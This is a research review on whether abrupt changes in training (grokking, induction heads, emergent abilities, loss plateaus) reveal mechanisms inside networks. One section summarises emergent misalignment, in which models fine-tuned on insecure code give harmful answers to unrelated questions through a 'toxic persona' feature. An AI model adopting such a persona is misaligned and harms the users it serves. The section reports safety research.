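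*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) claims that grokking resembles phase transitions in physics, based on how learning signals spread through networks of different sizes. The main experiments train networks on all four possible inputs of the XOR function. These experiments may show an abrupt change in learning, but they cannot show delayed generalization because there are no unseen inputs. For modular addition, Wang refers to a separate companion study.

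### Delayed generalization in language models

None of these experiments tests whether delayed generalization occurs when language models are pretrained on large amounts of text. Hampton and colleagues say applying their results to language would require separate evaluation. The delay may be shorter in language models, because it disappeared in Nanda and colleagues' experiments when the network kept receiving new examples. A language model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorize it before generalizing. Passages that occur many times, or facts that appear in only a few forms, might be exceptions.

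To demonstrate a delay in generalization, researchers would have to show that a model predicts some training examples well while still doing poorly on comparable unseen ones, and that this gap closes later in training. A sudden improvement such as the induction bump is not enough, because training and test loss can drop together, as they did when Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a constant supply of new sequences.

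## Have other sudden changes led to mechanisms?

Other sudden changes have led researchers to mechanisms, but most of these mechanisms were in small networks or closely resembled ones already known. In the most thoroughly tested case from a language model, researchers had described the mechanism years before others first linked it to a sudden change. Researchers found the most clearly new circuit by tracking the complexity of individual attention heads, rather than by following up a jump in behaviour.

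### Attention that follows grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, an early transformer. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and BERT learns to predict them from the words on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. Researchers had known since 2019 that some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

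They trained three models from different random weights and measured two things at each checkpoint. For the internal pattern, they used the model's attention to guess which word each word depends on grammatically, and counted how often the guess was right. For grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. To date a sudden change in a measure $f$, they looked for the step $t$ where the curve bends upward most sharply:

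$$\arg\max_t\; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the syntactic pattern appeared abruptly and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the grammar score jumped soon afterwards. The order was the same in all three runs, and the jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

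This order is what one would expect if the pattern makes the grammatical ability possible, but there were reasons for doubt. Across random seeds, models with more of the pattern were not better at the task. Ablating heads in the finished model could not show whether the model had needed the pattern in order to learn, so Chen and colleagues intervened during training, by adding a term to the loss:

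$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically connected words, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, and they trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

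| Training | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When they suppressed the pattern, the jump in grammar did not occur. This is stronger evidence than the timing, but their conclusion that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar seems too strong. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept most of their ability, and Chen and colleagues accept that these models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages the model from attending to the words most informative about the hidden one, which might hurt performance whether or not the model has specialised heads. And rewarding the pattern did not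 improve the grammar score.

The effect of suppressing the pattern depended on how long the suppression lasted. A short suppression made the pattern appear sooner and more strongly after the penalty was lifted. It also slightly improved the loss, but this improvement was no longer significant after longer training. After a long suppression, the sudden rise never happened. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models had gone through a different sudden change, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a strategy that competes with the syntactic one. Lifting the penalty in the middle of this change produced the worst models by every measure.

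So researchers used the timing of the drop in loss to test whether the syntactic heads mattered, not to find them, and the results mostly suggested that the heads did matter. With the alternative strategy, researchers did see the sudden change first. Chen and colleagues suggest that this strategy treats the text more like an unordered bag of words, but that description is much less detailed than a circuit.

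### Comparing the checkpoints on either side of a jump

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, came closer to starting from a sudden change. They used Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a list of digits that had restarted from 1 and reached 8. They counted a model as having the ability from the first checkpoint at which it ranked the right token highest. Some of the smaller models never gained the ability. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at different times for different seeds, and larger models gained it earlier on average.

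The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the two checkpoints as follows:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded where every head attended.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but made one head attend where it would attend in the later checkpoint. They repeated this for each head.
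3. They picked the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right token most, and gave the earlier checkpoint the later attention patterns of all these heads at once.

The earlier checkpoint could then do the task with most of the later one's performance. Transferring more heads improved performance further, so the ability did not depend on any single head. On the digit task, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern. The method gave similar results on three other tasks, including completing sentences with two names, a task Tigges and colleagues had traced.

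The researchers used the jump to choose which two checkpoints to compare, and the comparison identified the heads without a search for a particular type. The intervention changed only the attention patterns in the earlier network, so it also shows that new patterns are enough to bring out the ability. But they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt that they then used to demonstrate the effect, which makes a good result more likely. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so the change may have been fairly gradual within that interval. On the digit task, they found essentially the induction circuit again. The method works for finding heads, but it has not yet revealed a previously unknown mechanism.

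Baherwani and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which it receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The loss fell in separate steps, each of which came from learning which inputs determine one of the outputs. In the step they examined closely, two heads concentrated their attention at the same moment. When they biased every head's attention scores towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. As with the clamped induction circuits, supplying part of the solution removed the plateau.

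Attention patterns can start to form well before the loss drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that in small transformers on algorithmic tasks, attention moves gradually towards the right pattern before the sudden drop. Factual recall seems to develop in a similar order. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), the attention circuits that retrieve facts formed during a plateau, and performance improved rapidly afterwards. In both studies, comparing only the checkpoints around the sudden improvement would have missed part of the change.

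### Several jumps and a circuit for each

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, designed a problem that a network can't solve by copying. Each item has a label in each of three tasks. The network sees four items with their labels from one task, then has to label a fifth item that is not among the four. It therefore has to memorise the labels for every task and work out from the examples which task applies. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP.

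Accuracy rose in three sudden jumps with plateaus between them. Minegishi and colleagues marked a phase boundary wherever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 training steps, and looked at where the attention heads attended in each phase.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item attends to itself | The same | Only the new item |
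| About 75% | The new item attends to the example labels | The new item attends to itself | The new item and the labels, but not which label belongs to which item |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | The new item attends to the labels | The complete examples |

In the first phase, the network can only guess among the labels that the item has in the three tasks. The last circuit begins like the induction circuit, by joining each label to the item before it. An induction head would then retrieve one label, but this circuit combines all the examples to identify the task.

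The middle circuit is the surprising one, because it is not obvious how labels could help without their items. Suppose there are only two tasks, and the new item is "red" in one and "blue" in the other. If no two items share a label within a task and "blue" appears among the examples, "blue" belongs to some other item, so the answer must be "red". With $K$ items and four examples, the chance that the wrong label appears is $4/(K-1)$. The network is right whenever it appears and half the time otherwise, which gives an accuracy of

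$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could use only the attention patterns of the middle phase, and the networks' accuracy matched these values almost exactly. The formula also explains why the middle phase disappears when there are many items, since that phase is then almost no more accurate than the first.

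Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a jump that led to the discovery of an unknown mechanism. The steps in accuracy showed where to look, the attention maps differed from one step to the next, and a restricted training run confirmed the account of the middle circuit. The evidence for the other two circuits is mainly that measures of their attention patterns change at the same time as accuracy. The researchers had also built the network to be easy to interpret, with only two heads to inspect. When they gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose more smoothly, although attention still shifted abruptly.

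They looked for the same patterns in GPT2-XL, a trained 48-layer language model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the final position attended to the labels mostly in later ones, as in the last phase of the small network. This agrees with their account, but it is weak evidence for a circuit because they averaged over all the heads in each layer. They also studied only the finished model, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned in phases.

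*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a different kind of sharp switch, between networks trained on different numbers of tasks. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tasks memorised them, while those trained on more developed an induction head and generalised. Near the threshold, networks did one or the other, with few in between, depending on the random seed. The explanation is a race between the memorisation circuit and the induction circuit. To test this, the researchers slowed learning in the induction circuit only and, in a separate experiment, sped up memorisation by feeding the task's identity into an MLP. Both changes moved the threshold. This is good causal evidence about when each circuit wins, though the researchers already knew what an induction head was and used it to define the switch.

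### Measuring complexity instead of behaviour

All these studies depended on choosing a behaviour to watch. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to find changes without making that choice. They tracked the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, which measures roughly how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep the loss the same.

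The definition uses volume. Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller the volume shrinks, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it does so. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. The table shows this for a network with just two weights, $x$ and $y$, whose best values are zero.

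| Extra loss | $\lambda$ | Volume left after halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2$ | 1 | 50% |
| $x^2$ ($y$ has no effect) | 1/2 | 71% |
| $x^4$ ($y$ has no effect) | 1/4 | 84% |

If the loss curves upward in every direction, as in the first row, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. It is lower when many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so researchers also treat it as a measure of the solution's complexity.

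Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead start from a checkpoint and move the weights at random, while keeping them close to the starting point and favouring low loss. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss during this process, so it is low when the settings reached are nearly as good as the checkpoint. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) add in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that the true values for transformers are unknown, although they expect the estimates to rank components in the right order.

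The reason to expect sudden changes in $\lambda$ comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda = 10$ and a complex one has $\lambda = 40$ but a loss 0.05 lower. The simple one wins until $n$ reaches about 5,100, and then the preference switches to the complex one. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derived a switch like this for a one-layer network that learns the first step of the induction circuit. They predicted that attention would jump to the right pattern at a certain amount of training data, and found the transition both with Bayesian sampling and with ordinary training. In a version without softmax, the pattern started to grow from zero and then developed smoothly. This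 is the kind of result that could make the comparison with physics more than an analogy, but it covers one part of a circuit that researchers had already worked out.

Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two is not yet understood. They used the theory as a guide for dividing training into stages, placing a boundary wherever the curve of $\lambda$ briefly levelled off. They then looked for what had changed during each stage in a two-layer language model with about three million parameters and no MLPs.

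| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | Nothing that they could identify |

They did the same with a transformer that estimates a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. It first learned to answer zero, which is the best answer if it ignores the examples, and then to use them. In two later stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while $\lambda$ fell. During these stages many weights in the last rescaling step went to zero, so the network's answer depended on only a few directions of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that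 this accounts for part of the fall in $\lambda$.

These results show that $\lambda$ detects real changes. But the main changes it detected in the language model were ones that Olsson and colleagues had already described, and the researchers identified them with measures designed for those mechanisms. Although the paper's title uses the word "drives", the researchers leave it to later work to establish whether changes in $\lambda$ cause changes in structure. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict a transition before it happened.

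### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues applied the method to single heads in the same small language model, estimating $\lambda$ for one head at a time while holding all the other weights fixed. The curves for different heads looked alike early in training and then separated. A standard clustering program with no information about head types grouped the curves by shape. Its groups matched the types, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, that Wang and colleagues had assigned by other means.

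They also varied the text they measured the loss on. Two induction heads had almost the same $\lambda$ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, because removing that head harmed the model's predictions most on repeated text with punctuation and special characters.

The new circuit involved the heads that fitted none of the familiar types. These heads mostly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket. One head can store a simple multigram. Wang and colleagues suspected that more complicated ones need heads in both layers to work together, and that heads would have to give up some simple multigrams to do this. To test this, they estimated each head's $\lambda$ on text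 generated by a one-layer model, which can contain only the simpler patterns. As they expected, the values fell relative to those for ordinary text. They were surprised that the first-layer multigram heads had some of the largest falls, because ablation suggested that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training.

They proposed that the first-layer heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. They tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets. Replacing the first-layer heads' output with its average, only in the input to that head, raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where the curves had suggested a change. By the end of training, the same replacement made little difference for brackets that were not nested. A separate measure based on the weights also showed the two groups of heads becoming more strongly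 connected during the same period.

This is the clearest example of following a network through training and finding a circuit that nobody had described. The intervention confirms one of the circuit's connections and roughly when it formed. But the example is more about training than about sudden change, because a gradual divergence between two curves caught the researchers' attention, and they were already looking for cooperation between layers. Barez and colleagues add that the estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have used them on single heads only in toy models.

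### Harmful behaviour after fine-tuning

The case most directly relevant to safety occurs in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Models fine-tuned on something narrow and harmful, such as code with security holes, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for a sudden change behind it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a restricted form of fine-tuning called rank-1 LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns only two vectors to add to it:

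$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For any input, the addition can only push the output along the direction $b$, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches $a$. This makes it unusually easy to follow what the model learns. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that they found the model learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, in several model families and sizes, and that the transition was visible in both the learned weights and the misaligned behaviour. However, the same paper reports a later finding by Arnold and Lörch that the learning signal was strongest well before the behaviour changed, so the internal and behavioural changes may happen at different points in training.

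Other experiments did not find a dependable link between sudden changes in behaviour and changes inside the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned, realigned and misaligned again as the training data changed. The strength of the learning signal and the direction of the learned weights sometimes shifted, but not reliably when the behaviour did. The weights drifted back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The behaviour depended on superficial features of the training text. Models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this quick recovery disappeared when the experimenters evened out these features.

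The better-supported account of the mechanism came from comparing models and did not depend on a sudden change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features that influence the behaviour, including one for a "toxic persona", and finds that they become less active when further training on correct data makes the model behave well again. Its training curves do hint that the model began to write insecure code slightly before its misbehaviour spread to other subjects.

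*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant directions exist in the model before fine-tuning starts. The experimenters intervened both to stop the behaviour and to cause it. When they blocked these directions during fine-tuning, the misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data, whereas models in earlier studies had learned to get around milder penalties. If this is right, the narrow window that Turner and colleagues saw is the period in which a model starts to use directions it already had. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the window would then show what activated the mechanism, but finding out how the mechanism formed would require studying the original training.

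## When does a sharp curve mislead, and when does a smooth one hide a change?

A sharp curve misleads when its sharpness comes from the scoring, such as counting an answer only if every token is right. A smooth curve hides changes when it averages over many examples that improve at different times. The loss can even stay flat while the network makes steady progress internally. Researchers who use curves to decide what to investigate can therefore miss real changes or try to explain a jump that never happened in the network.

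### Jumps that come from the score

Most of this debate is about model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

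Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model's average score on exact match, which gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, is then $p^{10}$.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
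| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changes exact match, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.98 takes exact match from about 0.11 to 0.82. A plot of exact match alone would show a long failure followed by rapid success. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the accuracy of GPT-3 models on arithmetic fell roughly as the formula predicts when the answers got longer.

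Small test sets make the effect worse. If a model's true exact-match accuracy is 0.001, it will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions for two arithmetic tasks, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead of using exact match.

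Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared when they used the squared error of the probabilities instead. They also created jumps on purpose in networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

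These experiments show that the choice of score alone can produce a jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and continuous scores showed the same pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, while others persist as a split between random seeds, with results falling into two separate groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The findings are compatible,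 though, because some jumps remain under better measurement even if a jump in accuracy is poor evidence of an abrupt change.

### From model size to training time

Exact match depends on per-token accuracy in the same way across successive checkpoints as across models of different sizes. If per-token accuracy rises steadily during training, exact match will still rise late and steeply.

But a jump between model sizes doesn't imply a jump during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that models learned gradually during training even on tasks where final performance jumped with model size, although their scores fluctuated a great deal between checkpoints. A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found doesn't imply a brief change either. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a model may need many steps to cross even a narrow range of losses.

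Schaeffer and colleagues' critique hardly affects the induction bump. Loss is an average over individual tokens, so it has no cutoff and doesn't require several tokens to be right at once. The critique also assumes that loss falls smoothly, which it doesn't do at the bump. The critique applies more to few-shot accuracy, especially on tasks with long answers.

When Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked, test loss dropped suddenly along with the jump in accuracy, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy did not create the jump. Although test loss is a fair measure of what the network can do, it is a poor measure of when the network learned to do it, because the circuit had begun to form long before the drop.

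A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make a slow rise look sudden. In Power and colleagues' most striking run, the rise took several times as many steps as the long wait before it, but it looks sudden on such an axis.

### Smooth curves made of many jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that smooth loss curves may conceal a large number of abrupt changes. In their theory, what a network knows consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta, and the network either has a given quantum or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. The $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the average loss after the first $n$ quanta is approximately

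$$L_n \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss once the network has learned everything and $C$ is a constant. This is the smooth power law that researchers usually see when they plot loss against model size, even though each quantum arrives abruptly.

Michaud and colleagues showed that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden drops by training small networks on 500 subtasks at once. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of the subtasks, which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. On each subtask the loss stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the overall loss fell smoothly. The hundredth most common subtask made up only about 0.05% of the examples in their data, so learning it barely changed the average loss. The experiment is a proof of concept, because they built both the separate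 subtasks and their frequencies into the data.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical subtask. They also removed the simplifying assumption that quanta are independent. In their model, the time a network needs to learn a quantum is proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the share of examples that require it and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. For instance, a network should learn $x^8$ more easily if it can already square numbers. When a subtask combined two parts, its loss could fall to an intermediate level after the network learned one part and drop again after it learned the other.

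The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several. They can explain the more gradual improvement if most tokens depend on many quanta. But they concede that treating learning as smooth might be simpler, and that the sharp drops might be noise, which they couldn't rule out without several random seeds for each size.

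The theory is also less accurate about training time, which matters most for phase changes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also treats skills as discrete, reports that the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. So a smooth loss curve could hide many jumps, but its smoothness isn't evidence that they occurred.

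### Separating the changes in a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps without choosing a skill in advance. Grouping examples whose loss falls at the same time is a natural start, but one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore split each example's loss further, according to the direction in which the weights moved. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

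1. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in the space of weights along which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions they have already chosen. They discard directions along which the average loss did not fall over training.
2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, they estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along $b$. Apart from a small correction for curvature, the estimate is

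$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \; \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights $\theta$ moved in that direction. Adding up these changes gives one curve per example and direction. For each direction, a clustering program then groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

They first tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 128 + 345, the ones digits add to 13, so the model has to carry a 1 to get the tens digit right. When they clustered digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer, and no group contained more than 51% carries. POLCA, which wasn't set up to look for carrying, produced a group that was 97% carries.

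The evidence that the model learned these skills abruptly is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bent most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. This was true of 35.5% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. But every curve bends most sharply somewhere, so the count measures when the groups changed, not how suddenly. Some of the curves they plot do change quickly. With randomly chosen directions, the best group still had 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a hidden breakthrough. So the carrying skill shows up under quite different choices of direction, but the late changes depend heavily on that choice.

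A jump along one direction can also occur without a jump in the model's behaviour. The model's prediction depends on movement in all directions, so if an example's total loss falls smoothly, changes along other directions must have offset the jump.

The second experiment used a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and along one direction its loss moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Researchers could use these groups to decide where to start looking for mechanisms, but Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't trace the circuits behind them.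 The method would also need a lot of computing resources for large models, because it requires frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations.

### Progress behind a flat loss

Breaking down the loss by example doesn't help when the loss is flat on every example. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a single parity task, in which a network sees $n$ random bits and must report whether the sum of $k$ particular bits is odd or even. With 50 bits of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding two of the right bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third changes it half the time.

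Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved rapidly. None of a million runs finished very early, as some should have if training were a random search that eventually hits on the right bits. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights and much less on the random examples it saw.

Their mathematical analysis points to steady progress instead. From the beginning, the learning signal differs slightly for the bits that matter, and training gradually amplifies this difference. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before the network solves the task.

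A continuous score would not reveal this progress, because the loss is continuous and still stays flat. The late jump in behaviour is real, since the network can't do the task before it, but most of the learning happens earlier. In grokking, a circuit also forms gradually before behaviour changes, but the networks in Barak and colleagues' main experiments saw new examples at every step, so they had no training set to memorise. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern in other networks that saw their data only once.

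Whether the error plateaus before dropping suddenly can depend on the architecture, even when the task is the same. In two of Barak and colleagues' designs, whose neurons raise their input to the $k$-th power, the error fell steadily from the start.

### What to check before investigating a curve

The easiest check is to replot the change using a continuous measure, such as the probability of each correct token, with training steps on a linear axis. The test set has to be large enough to distinguish low scores from zero. If the change is still abrupt, the abruptness is not an artifact of the original score. If the overall curve is smooth, plotting different kinds of examples separately may reveal changes hidden in the average, as when Olsson and colleagues broke down the loss bump by token.

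Searching many curves is also risky, because some will jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although they put the number at around a million. A jump picked from so many curves needs confirmation in new runs.

Training with several random seeds can provide this, and it also shows how much the timing varies. Researchers should plot the runs separately. If the runs jump at different times, as Baherwani and colleagues' did, averaging them produces a gradual curve for the same reason that averaging subtasks does.

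A change in the learning rate or weight decay can bend the loss curve by itself, so researchers should check the training schedule. Kangaslahti and colleagues raised the learning rate for the first 100 steps and then kept it constant, so a change in learning rate can't explain anything they found after step 1,000. When the schedule changes near the event, researchers can repeat the run with that change earlier or later and see whether the event moves with it. They can also use the same schedule to train a network that can't form the suspected mechanism, as one-layer models couldn't in the case of the induction bump.

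## What made the successful investigations succeed?

The successful investigations seem to have depended mostly on small networks, mathematics that suited what the networks had learned, and tasks that the networks solved mainly with one mechanism. Sudden changes in training helped in both main cases, though in different ways, and neither revealed how the circuit works. This judgement rests on a few cases, mostly successes that researchers chose to publish.

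### What the sudden changes contributed

Elhage and colleagues had already published the induction circuit when Olsson and colleagues reported the loss bump. Because the mechanism was already known, Olsson and colleagues could give what was, as far as they knew, the first mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. The bump made the circuit look important because it connected a pair of heads in a toy model to an event in the training of much larger language models. It also gave researchers a way to test that connection. Olsson and colleagues could not read circuits from the weights of large models, so they tried to build an indirect case by watching structures form during training and disturbing them, which they compare to how a neuroscientist might study a developing brain or patients with brain injuries.

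Addition tables are of little interest in themselves, and researchers began examining networks that complete them because of grokking, the long delay before the networks generalised. Nanda then read the circuit from the weights of a finished network, which he could have done even if there had been no delay. Results from four networks that generalised without a delay support this. Nanda and colleagues trained them on 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the table, and in three of them, waves of the predicted form explained at least 96% of the variation in the logits, compared with 95% in the network they had studied in detail. In the network trained on 80% of the table, the figure was only 64%.

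The delay before generalisation appeared only with some settings, so someone who had started with a modulus of 401 instead of 113 might have seen nothing worth investigating. With the larger modulus, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs instead of 3,800, and networks trained on that share generalised immediately at every weight decay that Nanda and colleagues tried. Networks trained on 20% also generalised immediately, while those trained on 5 or 10% memorised their examples and never generalised.

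In *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013), the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden argue that researchers characterise a phenomenon before they look for its mechanism, because the characterisation determines which parts and activities are relevant. Researchers often have to revise it later. The work on grokking followed this order. The work on induction heads partly reversed it, since researchers first had a component that follows a simple rule and then looked for a larger phenomenon that it might explain. They chose the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Şahin and colleagues later found that the sudden improvement in that measure seems to consist mainly of better copying. The account of the circuit has held up well, but researchers have had to narrow their description of what it explains.

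### Comparing the cases

The table compares five investigations. Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammar heads in BERT. Minegishi and colleagues found a different circuit in the three-task network after each jump in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for nested brackets by tracking the complexity of individual heads.

| | Induction heads in small models | Fourier circuit | Grammar heads | Three-task network | Nested brackets |
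|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for the behaviour | Loss gap | Test loss | Grammar score | Accuracy | Chosen afterwards |
| Use of a sudden change | Test a known circuit | Choose the problem | Test known heads | Find the circuits | None |
| Small enough to analyse completely | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful mathematics | Matrix products | Waves | None | Formula for guessing | Complexity estimates |
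| One mechanism dominates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in each phase | No |
| Researchers altered how it formed | Yes | Yes | Yes | For one circuit | No |
| Result | Detailed circuit | Detailed algorithm | Evidence that the heads matter | Three circuits, one well confirmed | One confirmed connection |

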